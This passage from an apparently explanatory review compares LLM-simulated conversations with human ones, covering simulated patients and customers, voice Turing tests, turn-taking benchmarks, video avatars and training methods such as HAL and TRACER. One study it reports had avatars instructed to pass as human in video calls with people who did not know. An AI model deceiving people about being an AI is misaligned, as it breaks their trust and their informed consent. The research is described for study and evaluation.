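The largest difference in variability appears in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, from October 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 240 people with a range of distress levels talking to a GPT-5.4 chatbot, and the researchers compared these simulated people's messages with patients' messages in real counselling transcripts. If one real and one synthetic conversation were picked at random, arousal would vary more from turn to turn in the real one about 96 per cent of the time. The groups differed in valence by about two standard deviations.

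Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers scored each turn. They averaged the ratings of all its words, and an average over more words varies less. Quadrupling the number of words halves the random variation. The synthetic patients wrote longer turns, so their scores would have been steadier even if their emotions had changed just as much. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using windows of exactly ten words, and they found no such gap in valence. But their synthetic conversations came from a different model and prompt, so window size may not explain the whole difference between the studies.

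The paper also defines volatility as the standard deviation of a patient's scores when describing its method, but as the average change from one turn to the next in its results. The tenant's conversations show that the choice of definition can matter. Under either definition, the real and synthetic patients are not fully comparable, because the real patients were talking to human counsellors and the synthetic ones to a chatbot.

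### Simulated patients with a live partner

Most of these conversations had no human participant, but a trainee or customer talking to a simulated person can say unexpected things. Timing problems can appear early in such roles. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated patients with depression, tracks whether a patient is still describing the problem or has begun to see it differently. More than 40 per cent of human patients were still describing the problem throughout the first 16 turns, whereas simulated patients moved on at around the third turn and their messages were becoming positive by the fourth. In the two-model crisis chats, by contrast, simulated patients stayed distressed, so simulated patients do not consistently recover too quickly or too slowly.

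The results are more encouraging for a system in which students led the conversation. *CPM-MultiAgent* (2026) describes a simulated patient whose emotions change according to how the patient would appraise what has just happened. Experts rated the simulation 4.22 out of 5 on average in complete dialogues, almost the same as in short tests with a single emotional trigger (4.23). Four language models used as judges rated the overall simulation in the student-led dialogues lower than the experts did, between 2.85 and 3.41, but gave higher scores for emotional expression and continuity.

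These ratings measure plausibility and don't show whether the patient's emotions changed as a real patient's would. Experts might also accept a sudden recovery if each message sounded natural. In a stricter test, trained people would talk to simulated patients and, at random points, send either a fitting reply or a badly timed one, chosen by chance. If the patients respond to the other person, their distress should differ after the two kinds of reply. The random choice would rule out a shared timetable or joint authorship as the cause of that difference.

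## What changes when the conversation is spoken

Most of the research described so far compared written words, even when the original conversations were phone calls or filmed therapy sessions. A transcript leaves out much of what listeners use to judge a speaker's mood. Suppose the tenant's friend phones to ask whether she is all right, and the transcript of her answer reads "Yeah, I'm fine." The friend will probably believe her if she says it brightly and at once, but probably not if she says it flatly after a long breath.

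### What the voice adds

Prosody is the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech. Stress alone can change the meaning of a sentence. Someone who says "I've got *six* weeks" is complaining about how little time there is, while someone who says "I've *got* six weeks" is telling the listener not to worry. Fillers such as "um" give a speaker time to think and often signal doubt. Laughter, audible breaths and an unsteady voice can show relief or strain that the speaker denies in words.

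Speakers also have to coordinate from moment to moment. Listeners use backchannels, the linguists' term for responses like "mhm" and "yeah", to show attention without taking the turn. People interrupt, talk over each other and pause in the middle of a thought. In English conversation, the gap between one speaker and the next is typically about a quarter of a second. A text chatbot can take several seconds to answer without seeming odd, but on the phone a silence of that length sounds like hesitation or a bad connection.

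### Three ways to build a voice system

A speech-to-speech system takes in speech and answers in speech. In the oldest design, called a cascade, one program transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a voice synthesiser reads it aloud. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that the first ChatGPT voice feature worked this way, and that it was slow and lost information between the steps. The language model in a cascade would receive the tenant's answer as three words with no tone of voice, and the synthesiser would have to guess the right tone for the reply.

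In the second design, a single model processes and produces audio, so it can use the user's tone of voice and answer faster. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an average response time of 320 milliseconds, close to a person's. But these models still worked in turns, and a small separate program, the turn detector, had to detect when the user had finished. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that the system cuts the user off if the detector responds too early and seems slow if it waits too long.

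The newest design is full-duplex, meaning the model listens and speaks at the same time. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, decides many times a second whether to talk, wait or interrupt, and it can produce backchannels (short acknowledgments such as "mm-hm"). It passes harder questions to a text model and keeps talking while it waits for the answer.

### A Turing test with recorded conversations

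In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the first Turing test of speech-to-speech systems. Twenty-eight volunteers went to a studio and recorded 20- to 60-second conversations with nine systems, in English or Chinese. Some prompts gave the system a role, such as the speaker's mother hearing about a bad exam result, and some also told it to sound human. For comparison, the researchers used conversations between two people and conversations they had synthesised from scripts.

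By September 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgments on a website set up as a game. They listened to a recording and decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. The table shows how often they chose "human". A dash means the researchers did not test the system in that language.

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Synthesised script, Nari-TTS | 37.8% | – |
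| Synthesised script, Spark-TTS | 25.6% | 36.6% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 30.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.9% | – |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20.0% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 13.3% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 | 6.7% | 16.4% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | – | 14.0% |

No system reached the 50 per cent that Li and colleagues required for a pass. Judges heard one conversation at a time, so a bias towards either answer would affect these figures. The sensitivity index corrects for that by comparing the two rates:

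d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of people judged human) − Φ⁻¹(share of machines judged human)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, and d′ is 0 if judges cannot tell humans from machines. For GPT-4o in Chinese, d′ was 0.52 − (−0.74), or 1.26. For GPT-4 in Jones and Bergen's two-party text game of 2024, it was 0.34. Judges were much better at telling humans from machines in the spoken experiment than in the text one, although the two experiments differed in many other ways.

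The ranking of the nine systems is unreliable, because each percentage comes from nine recordings and about 60 judgments on average. The English baseline for real people is weaker still. Across both languages, judges recognised 70.3 per cent of the real people as human. If that figure pools all the judgments, the share x that concerned English recordings must satisfy

0.867x + 0.700(1 − x) = 0.703

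which gives x ≈ 0.02. The rate of 86.7 per cent may therefore depend on a few dozen judgments at most. The Chinese rate of 70 per cent is better supported, and it is still about three times that of the best system.

Li and colleagues prepared the recordings in ways that probably helped the systems. They equalised the pauses between speakers, discarded many of the human conversations with interruptions, and left out recordings in which a system said it was an AI. Judges also could not ask questions or interrupt, which they could have done in a live call. But the systems' prompts were much shorter than the persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in text chat, so careful instructions might have made some systems more convincing.

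The judges most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent for the least familiar. The length of the recording had no significant effect.

### Eighteen signs of a machine

To find out what made the systems recognizable as machines, Li and colleagues had 36 graduate students rate the second speaker on 18 dimensions, without telling them whether that speaker was a machine. The students rated each dimension from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like), with 3 meaning unclear or not present in the recording.

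| Category | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Meaning and habits of speech | memory, logical coherence, pronunciation accuracy, switching between languages, vagueness, fillers, metaphor and implied meaning |
| Prosody and other sounds | rhythm, intonation, stress, non-verbal sounds |
| Traces of the body | breath and saliva sounds, unstable pronunciation, accent |
| Persona | excessive agreement, written style |
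| Emotion | emotion in the words, emotion in the voice |

The systems came close to people on memory, coherence and pronunciation. They did much worse on prosody. Their rhythm was mechanical, they rarely paused where the context called for it, and their stress was weak or misplaced. They also rarely used fillers, audible breaths or vague words such as "probably". They were too formal, and they agreed, apologised and thanked the user too often. One system called a user's five-day trip to Korea "absolutely amazing".

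The systems expressed emotion poorly in their wording and even more poorly in their voice. Li and colleagues link the weak vocal emotion to the rigid prosody. A system can write a sentence that expresses appropriate worry but read it in a neutral tone, and a test of the text alone would miss this.

The ratings are less independent than they look, because three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed the students' work and changed 29 per cent of the ratings, by about two points on average. They changed 35 per cent of the ratings for emotion in the words. An expert who knows that a speaker is a machine may hear its sadness as false. Li and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the revised ratings detected machines more accurately, but this does not show that each rating measures the quality it names. The broad contrast between good coherence and poor prosody is probably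 sound, but the exact size of the emotional gap is doubtful.

### AI models as judges of speech

Li and colleagues also gave 430 of the recordings to nine AI models that can process audio, which were right 45 per cent of the time on average, compared with 73 per cent for people. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63 per cent. It would have scored 67 per cent by always answering "machine", because only a third of the recordings had a human second speaker. GPT-4o's audio model tended to answer "human". It correctly identified 96 per cent of the real people but only one of the 144 synthesised conversations.

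The researchers then trained their own judge, using an audio model called Qwen2.5-Omni. It first learned to predict the 18 ratings, z₁ to z₁₈, and then combined them into a single score:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₈z₁₈

The weights w show how much each dimension contributed to a verdict. This judge was right 96 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent on synthesised conversations, which were not in its training data. It averaged 91 per cent before the researchers searched thousands of settings for the best combination, and that figure may be a safer estimate. As with text, the recordings contained evidence of their source that human judges did not use.

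### Good voices and good conversation

The synthesised conversations help separate how a voice sounds from how the speaker behaves. Li and colleagues based some scripts on real conversations and had GPT-4o write others, with fillers added. They then used clones of the volunteers' voices to read both parts, left about a fifth of a second between turns and added background noise.

In Chinese, judges rated the synthesised speakers as human 37 per cent of the time, real people 70 per cent of the time, and the eight systems 16 per cent of the time on average. If the scripts were as natural as real speech, the gap between the synthesised speakers and real people would come from the voice. Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the synthesised speakers and the eight systems to the systems' weaker understanding, role-playing and reasoning.

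That division is only approximate. The synthesised voices were copies of ordinary people's voices, while the systems used their own, so the systems may have sounded more artificial as well as behaved less naturally. Judges of a synthesised conversation also had no real voice to compare with the artificial one. A cleaner experiment would use the same synthesiser to read transcripts of people and of the systems.

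A cloned voice can convince people who only listen to it and don't converse with it. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60 per cent of the time.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used stock AI voices instead of clones. Two men and two AI voices read the same scam-call openings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, with every "uh" and "um" written into the script. The 22 listeners were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, and most of them labelled five of the eight human clips as AI. A result so far below half suggests that listeners heard a difference and misread it, although Bhatti and colleagues conclude that people cannot tell the voices apart. People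 reading out a scripted "um" may well sound less natural than they do in conversation. With only four voices, the study can't show how often AI voices in general pass as human.

These recordings test whether a voice sounds human or like a particular person. The clone's operator could have typed every word in advance. To hold a conversation, a system must also understand unexpected answers and reply at the right moment.

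### Knowing when to stay silent

Li and colleagues equalised the pauses, so we can learn little about timing from their results. Researchers often measure timing with Full-Duplex-Bench. As *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains, the benchmark plays a user's speech to a system and records how often the system takes the turn. The system should take the turn when the user finishes or interrupts, but not when the user only pauses.

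A system can be good at responding when a user finishes speaking or interrupts, but bad at staying silent when the user only pauses. The full-duplex model in *D2* (2026) responded in about 99 per cent of the tests of turn-taking and interruption, but stayed silent in only 21 per cent of the pauses. Another model, BayLing-Duplex, stayed silent in 72 per cent of the pauses but took more than five seconds to answer. Even recognising the end of a turn is hard, and the best of the 14 systems in *TurnBench* (2026) detected 84.5 per cent of turn ends.

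*People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) compared what voice systems did with what people had done at the same point in 176 unscripted conversations. Each system received the conversation up to a pause or the end of a turn, then heard the speaker live. The human listener had stayed quiet at every pause in the test.

| System | Silent at a pause | Delay after a turn ended | Length of reply (person = 1) |
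|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime | at most 2% | 0.5 s | about 3.5 |
| Grok Voice | at most 2% | 0.9 s | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | at most 2% | 1.7 s | about 3.5 |
| Moshi (full-duplex) | 39% | 0.1 s | about 3.5 |
| PersonaPlex (full-duplex) | 22% | 1.1 s | 7.8 |

Moshi's short delay is misleading because Moshi was often already talking when the other speaker's turn ended. The reply lengths for the two full-duplex models are also uncertain, since most of their replies reached the 30-second limit and the researchers could not confirm that the models were speaking throughout.

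The first three systems replied at almost every pause, but they usually started speaking after the speaker had resumed. Grok began speaking during the fewest pauses only because it was slow. A person telling one of these systems about losing a flat would keep hearing replies to half-finished thoughts.

Bastani and Modarressi set these three systems to respond after a short silence, which explains part of the result. With a detector that also uses meaning, GPT Realtime spoke during only 6 per cent of the pauses. But it still replied after 88 per cent of the pauses, typically six seconds after the person had started talking again. The researchers also chose lively conversations and pauses likely to prompt a reply, and they did not test GPT-Live.

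Their memory test qualifies Li and colleagues' finding that memory is close to human, which was based on recordings of less than a minute that gave the systems little chance to forget. When asked about a fact from the first 30 seconds of a conversation, the two full-duplex models, which had heard it as audio, answered correctly about a fifth of the time. The other three models, which had received most of the conversation as text, were right 41 to 60 per cent of the time.

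In *DuplexWorld* (2026), five voice agents received similar scores for sound quality, between 3.13 and 3.40. Their turn-taking scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.65. Sound quality was almost unrelated to how many tasks an agent completed.

### What companies report about newer systems

OpenAI says people strongly preferred GPT-Live to its previous voice mode in conversations of five to ten minutes. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, and that Speak, a language-learning company, found almost 80 per cent fewer interruptions of learners than with earlier systems. These results are good evidence of progress over older products, but none compares GPT-Live with a person.

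Nuance Labs, a Seattle start-up, measured how closely the reply times of Emma, its video avatar with a full-duplex model, match people's. *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) reports the results for 1,785 questions from the company's own recordings of real conversations. The timing of Emma's model overlapped with people's by 89 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the next closest system. Fox (2026), in *AI video chatbots are remarkably lifelike*, notes that no independent researchers have verified these figures.

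The overlap appears to compare two distributions of reply times. If so, a high value would not show that the model is quick where a person would be quick and hesitant where a person would hesitate. Some of the competitors' times also included network delay, which can matter a great deal. If human reply times formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, a system with perfect timing and an extra delay of 0.3 seconds would overlap by only

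2 × Φ(−0.3 / (2 × 0.4)) ≈ 71 per cent

### Faces as well as voices

The best independent evidence on video avatars comes from systems older than Emma. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, put 200 people into video calls without telling them that their partner would be an AI. The avatars had instructions to present themselves as human. Afterwards, 80.5 per cent of participants said they had noticed that their partner was an AI within ten seconds, and 1 per cent said they never had.

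Those figures may be too high. The question asked how long it had taken to realise that the partner was an AI, so some participants may have become certain only when they read it. The study also had no human partners for comparison, so it can't show how often participants would have suspected a real person of being an AI.

The clues people mentioned most often were unnatural movement (18 per cent of responses), the tone and pattern of the voice (16 per cent) and facial expression (11 per cent). Fewer than 7 per cent mentioned delay, although the avatars took 3.8 seconds to answer on average. Partly because the avatars hesitated little, they spoke about 153 words a minute, compared with 104 for the participants. Participants gave the conversation itself the largest share of "very realistic" ratings, so what the avatars said seems to have been less of a problem than how they looked and sounded.

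Among software detectors, the best one for text was more accurate than the best one for audio. Its error rate was 8 per cent on one company's avatars and 23 per cent on another's, compared with 23 and 26 per cent for the audio detector. The other two text detectors did no better than guessing.

Emma might do better in such calls, but the company does not let its avatars claim to be human. Fox reports that people had spent over 100,000 hours in more than a million conversations through the company's public preview by 23 November 2026. That shows how popular the avatars are, but the users knew they were talking to an AI.

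Emma's face and voice come from the actress Courtney Goffney, who licensed her likeness to Nuance Labs. In Skinner's *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* (2026), Goffney says talking to Emma is like looking in a mirror that moves differently from her. She also stresses that she and Emma are separate. The company designed Emma's personality as a separate character, so even a perfect copy of Goffney's face and voice would not make talking to Emma like talking to Goffney.

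## Where the gap comes from and what narrows it

The gap between simulated and human conversation has four main explanations: training as an assistant, a shortage of private conversations in the training data, the use of one model to write both speakers, and the model's lack of lived experience. Only the effect of assistant training has good experimental evidence. Some experiments bear on the use of one model for both speakers, and the other two explanations are still conjecture.

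### Training a model to be an assistant

Base models write replies that are harder to detect than those of instruction-tuned models. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether base models also predict human behaviour better. They assembled transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to indicate whether each was a real word. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to people's actual responses.

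Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. Predictions worsened by an average of 0.11 standard deviations after instruction tuning and 0.14 after training in step-by-step reasoning. These effects are small and come from psychology experiments rather than conversations. The models' most likely answer also matched people's less often after post-training, so they had not just become more certain of the same answers.

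Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show how this can happen even when people wrote all the training data. Developers commonly train assistants on people's judgements of which reply is better, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. If the model starts out writing exactly as people do, this training aims at

p_new(y) ∝ p_human(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

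where p_human(y) is the share of people who would give reply y, r(y) is how much readers like it, and β sets how tightly the training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose 70 per cent of friends would answer the tenant with a short question and 30 per cent with warm sympathy, and that exp(r/β) is three times as large for the sympathetic reply. The trained model would aim to be sympathetic 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56 per cent of the time. Readers would like it better, but it would be less like people.

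The researchers tested this by training two small models on human answers from Reddit and the StackExchange question-and-answer sites. In some versions they weighted all answers equally, and in others they gave more weight to the answers readers had liked more, or to those readers had liked less. Favouring either kind led the models to assign lower probability to unseen human answers than equal weighting did. Assigning the same weights at random lowered that probability at least as much.

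This result follows partly from arithmetic, since any uneven weighting moves the target away from the full range of human answers. It shows that removing machine-written text from the training data would not be enough to prevent the problem, but it doesn't show how much of a commercial assistant's politeness comes from preference training.

Safety training may suppress hostility in particular. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that such training makes models less convincing as villains and morally ambiguous characters. The same effect may extend to milder roles, such as an angry customer, that also require a model to be unpleasant.

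A model can also keep its assistant habits when it plays someone else. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it tried to answer its own question about 60 per cent of the time.

### Missing private conversations

People seldom publish conversations in which they tell a friend they are afraid of losing their home. Base models learn largely from public text, so they may have seen few real examples of how such conversations develop. This explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly.

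A shortage of data can't explain the whole gap, because models also fail where public examples are plentiful. Pagan and colleagues' models wrote single replies to social media posts, and a classifier still identified most of the replies as machine-written. To test the effect of private data directly, researchers could train one copy of a base model on private conversations, with the speakers' consent, and another on the same amount of public text, then compare the emotional trajectories the two copies produce.

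### One model writing both speakers

When one model writes a whole conversation, the patient's relief may follow a script rather than the counsellor's replies. Gong and colleagues gave this explanation for the apparent responsiveness of the planned counselling dialogues. Giving each speaker a separate model removes this source of false responsiveness, but it doesn't make the speakers respond to each other. The patients in Gong and colleagues' two-model chats were even steadier, partly because of the prompt, and *Empath* also found unrealistic paths with both methods, which suggests that joint authorship isn't the main problem.

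In *EmoTrace*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) added more planning instead. They considered the help-seekers in generated dialogues too stable and compliant, so they gave each seeker emotional patterns that the conversation could activate and used a separate part of the program to control the trajectory. The new dialogues did better than earlier ones on emotional richness and empathy. This suggests that a planned conversation need not be emotionally flat, though richer emotion is not necessarily more realistic.

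### No life behind the words

According to this explanation, the tenant's fear fades too easily because the model playing her has nothing at stake. A real tenant would still have six weeks to move out, however well the conversation went. The model has only the text, and nothing happens to it if she finds no flat.

People playing a role have no stake either, and they also seem to show less emotion. Participants playing customers in Zhou and colleagues' study rarely expressed frustration, and the patients in the filmed counselling demonstrations seemed less responsive to the counsellor's strategy than people in real support chats. Some of what looks artificial in a simulation may therefore come from role-playing rather than the machine. Researchers could check this by comparing models with real tenants and with people acting as tenants. If the actors made the same mistakes as the models, the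 lack of a stake would be a good explanation.

### HAL: rewarding a model for seeming human

If preference training made models less like humans in conversation, training on a different preference might reverse that. In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) used transcripts of the 557 games from Jones and Bergen's Turing test in which both conversations had at least 50 words. Several language models read each pair of conversations, guessed which witness was human and gave three to five reasons. GPT-5 guessed correctly most often, 65 per cent of the time, so the researchers used its 2,735 reasons. A program grouped similar reasons, and a language model condensed the groups into 32 statements, such as "Uses lowercase texting style."

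GPT-5 then rated from 1 to 5 how well each statement described each witness. Using these ratings, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to separate people from machines. They kept the 16 statements with the largest weights, which together classified 77 per cent of the witnesses correctly. The human-likeness score of a conversation is

score = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w₁₆A₁₆ − 2.66

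where A₁ to A₁₆ are the ratings and w₁ to w₁₆ the weights. Keeping replies brief and casual has the largest weight, 1.37, so one more point on that rating multiplies the odds that the witness is human by about four. Typing errors (0.71), lowercase text (0.47) and impatience (0.26) also raise the score. Some traits that GPT-5 had listed as human lower it, including playful humour (−0.31) and emojis (−0.25). The models in these games may have overdone them, since many had a slangy persona.

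To turn the score into training data, the researchers had eight models write 12,600 medical conversations for 1,800 invented patients. They formed 7,175 pairs in which one conversation scored clearly higher than the other. They trained seven models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on these pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The models' human-likeness scores rose, and larger models did not clearly gain more than smaller ones.

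Finally, 69 people played a doctor and chatted with two simulated patients side by side, which produced 326 usable comparisons. A model received full credit when a participant was certain it was the more human of the two, three-quarters if they thought this was only likely, and half for a tie. The trained version of Qwen2.5-14B received 61.8 per cent of the possible credit, the original version 53.6 per cent and GPT-4o-mini 34.3 per cent.

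These figures include comparisons with GPT-4o-mini, an easy opponent for both versions of Qwen. The researchers also calculated Elo ratings, a system from chess that takes the opponent's strength into account. The trained version's rating was about 38 points above the original's, which means an expected score in direct comparisons of

1 / (1 + 10^(−38/400)) ≈ 0.55

The published totals imply only 108 direct comparisons between the two versions, so an advantage this small could be due to chance. No human played a patient, so the test also doesn't show how close the trained model came to a person.

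HAL's method fits Yuan and colleagues' theory. They show that preference training leads a model to human behaviour only if the reward for each reply is

r(y) = β × log[p_human(y) / p_model(y)] + a constant

The reward for a reply must rise with the ratio of how often people would write it to how often the model would. Readers' choices in three collections of ordinary preferences showed no consistent sign of this pattern. HAL's score roughly estimates such a ratio, but it covers only 16 traits and comes from other models' conversations.

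The 16 traits also leave out most emotion. Three of the original 32 statements were about brief empathy, small personal emotions, and personal experiences and feelings. None is among the final 16, so impatience is almost the only feeling that raises the score.

### TRACER: training on whole conversations

In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated customer on real chats between customers and an automated service agent for businesses such as car dealers and clinics. Before training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled every customer message with a likely reason for it and an interest level from 0 (leaving) to 5 (giving contact details). A little over half of the real customers in the test data gave their contact details.

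The best-known version of the simulator has 7 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate customers' messages from 6,312 conversations. In the second stage it held its own conversations with a service agent, starting from the same situations as real customers, and received a reward for each whole conversation. Half of the reward depended on ending at the same level of interest as the real customer, and 30 per cent on following a similar path. (The rest was for correct formatting.) The path reward is

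exp[−(D + |T* − T|) / T]

where T and T* are the numbers of messages from the real and the simulated customer. D is the total difference in interest after a program has lined up the two sequences, allowing one to move more slowly than the other. Suppose the real customer's interest goes 2, 3, 4, 1. A simulated customer who goes 2, 2, 3, 4, 1 takes one message longer but follows the same path, so D is 0 and the reward is exp(−1/4), or 0.78. One who goes 2, 3, 4, 5 gets keener just when the real customer loses interest, so D is 4 and the reward is exp(−4/4), or 0.37. The reward drops to a fifth of its value if the simulated customer's interest hardly changes.

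With imitation alone, only 12 per cent of the simulated customers gave their contact details, compared with 51 per cent of real ones. After the second stage, 50 per cent did, and the simulated customer made the same decision as the real one 79 per cent of the time. Customers simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no special training, gave their details in 6 per cent of conversations, and those simulated by one of ByteDance's Doubao models did so in 80 per cent.

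Across 500 sessions, trained annotators then read a real and a simulated conversation from customers with the same profile and tried to pick the real one. They were right more than 98 per cent of the time with general-purpose models, 61.8 per cent with the imitation-only version and 49.5 per cent with TRACER. If each session counts once, the 95 per cent confidence interval for TRACER is 45 to 54 per cent, which is good evidence that the annotators could do little better than guess.

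The annotators also chose from a list of reasons why a customer seemed non-human. The table shows how often they chose some of them. "Doubao Character" is a model made for role-play.

| Reason | Gemini | Doubao Pro | Doubao Character | Imitation only | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of human imperfection | 96.6% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| Too much information at once | 87.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
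| Too cooperative | 81.0% | 85.8% | 82.2% | 30.4% | 27.2% |
| Overly neat structure | 43.4% | 50.6% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 17.0% |
| Out of character | 38.4% | 46.2% | 42.8% | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| Abrupt changes of emotion | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Imitation alone removed most of the unnatural perfection and the overload of information. Excessive cooperation persisted more, and the second stage barely reduced it. The annotators were told in their instructions that typing errors and fillers suggest a human, so a lack of imperfection was probably the obvious reason for them to choose.

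Few annotators noticed abrupt changes of emotion in any model. This is weak evidence about emotional realism, because customers asking about a car may express little emotion, or annotators may overlook such changes. The evidence on responsiveness is better. In a separate check of 200 conversations, annotators marked how they expected the customer's interest to change after the agent tried something, such as offering a discount. The interest of TRACER's simulated customers fell in 89 per cent of the cases where annotators expected a fall and rose in 81 per cent of those where they expected a rise. This is promising, but the check measured interest rather than emotion, and compared it with annotators' expectations rather than real customers' reactions. The researchers did not test open-ended social conversation.

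### UserLM and HumanLM

Naous and colleagues built UserLM by training a base model on the users' side of 343,951 ChatGPT conversations. Given a general description of what the user wants, the model learns to write each of the user's messages and to end the conversation when the real user did. Pangram, the detector that did well on ordinary prose, rated real users' opening messages 90 per cent likely to be human on average, and UserLM's 80 per cent. It rated those from GPT-4o and other prompted assistants no more than about 3 per cent likely to be human, even though these assistants had been told to make occasional typing errors.

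GPT-4o solved 74.6 per cent of a set of coding and mathematics tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4 per cent when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues see the lower score as a more realistic estimate. But part of the drop may have occurred because UserLM added demands that were not in the original task in 44 per cent of conversations.

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that copying a person's words teaches a model the wrong thing, because people can express the same opinion in very different words. Someone who thinks a plan is bad might write "bad idea" one day and a sarcastic "well, what a promising start" the next. When the researchers trained a model to imitate users' replies, it captured their tone well but often took the opposite side.

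HumanLM therefore describes the user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and communication style, then reasons from these descriptions to a reply. During training, a language model scores how well a description such as "empathy towards victims" agrees with the user's real reply, and HumanLM learns to produce descriptions that score higher. On six collections of real comments, reviews, chats and emails, its replies beat the best alternative by 16.3 per cent on average. They still matched the real replies poorly, with an average score of 13.2 out of 100, compared with 9.5 for the untrained model.

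In one test, 111 people each replied to a Reddit post and compared their reply with three simulated ones. HumanLM's was the most similar for 41.4 per cent of participants, compared with 30.6 and 27.9 per cent for the other two models. Participants also mentioned that it got the strength of an emotion right, for example mild indignation. But this test covered only single replies. On the chats with AI assistants, HumanLM scored only 6.1, barely ahead of the best alternative, so there is little evidence that modelling a user's state makes emotion more realistic over a conversation.

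Neither HumanLM nor UserLM works well far from its training data. When playing customers in the airline and retail tasks, both were less like people than GPT-4o, which had no special training. GPT-4o scored 71.2 for overall likeness, while a version of HumanLM scored 46.9. UserLM sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. When the TRACER team trained HumanLM on their own data, only 13 per cent of the customers it simulated gave their contact details. Rewards based on the whole conversation worked better than matching the state underlying each reply, at least for predicting a customer's decision.

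### Larger and newer models

Larger and newer assistants are not reliably more human-like by default. Binz and colleagues found that newer base models predicted people better, but that post-training weakened these predictions more with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models. The loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Zhou and colleagues found that when models simulated customers, the more capable models in OpenAI's GPT series were closer to people, but this did not hold reliably in other families.

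Size can even be a disadvantage in an assistant that plays a user. In the test with the multiple-choice question, GPT-4o-mini stayed in the user's role twice as often as GPT-4o. But when Naous and colleagues trained base models on users' messages, the version with 8 billion parameters beat the one with 1 billion on every measure. Larger models can evidently learn to imitate people better, but only if they are trained to do so.

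Instructions can help a model pass as human, but it may still be poor at simulating a particular person or a whole population. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed as human with a persona prompt, and ChatGPT 5.2 could write a suitable prompt itself. But Yuan and colleagues found that a persona changed a model's average style more than it restored the variety among people answering the same question. Binz and colleagues found that giving models details such as a participant's age, education and diagnoses hardly changed the models' predictions of that person's behaviour.

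Special training has produced the largest improvements so far. Besides TRACER, Binz and colleagues point to Centaur, a model adapted to psychology experiments through other training. That training improved its predictions of people's behavior on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations, more than twice the average loss from instruction tuning.

### Whether better style brings better emotion

Style and emotion do not seem to improve together. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of simulated and real chatbot users, GPT-5.2 matched real users' emotions much more closely than GPT-4o-mini did, but it also wrote much more, which made its style less human. UserLM wrote short messages and came close to the overall mix of emotions, but it didn't reproduce how emotion varied with the subject. For example, real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names,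 and UserLM's messages didn't show this difference.

HAL's training made conversations casual without reliably improving emotional skill. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the three smallest models gained between 4 and 13 points, while the four larger ones lost up to 2.4. Even a large gain on this kind of test would not show more realistic emotion.

The limited evidence on the newest models shows the same pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote fluently, but they responded too weakly to the counsellor in the generated support chats and objected too often when they played chatbot users.

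### A product decision or a limit of the technology

One could object that the gap is weak evidence of what language models can do. Companies sell assistants, and few customers want one that is curt, forgetful or in a bad mood. If developers wanted human-like conversation, they could train for it.

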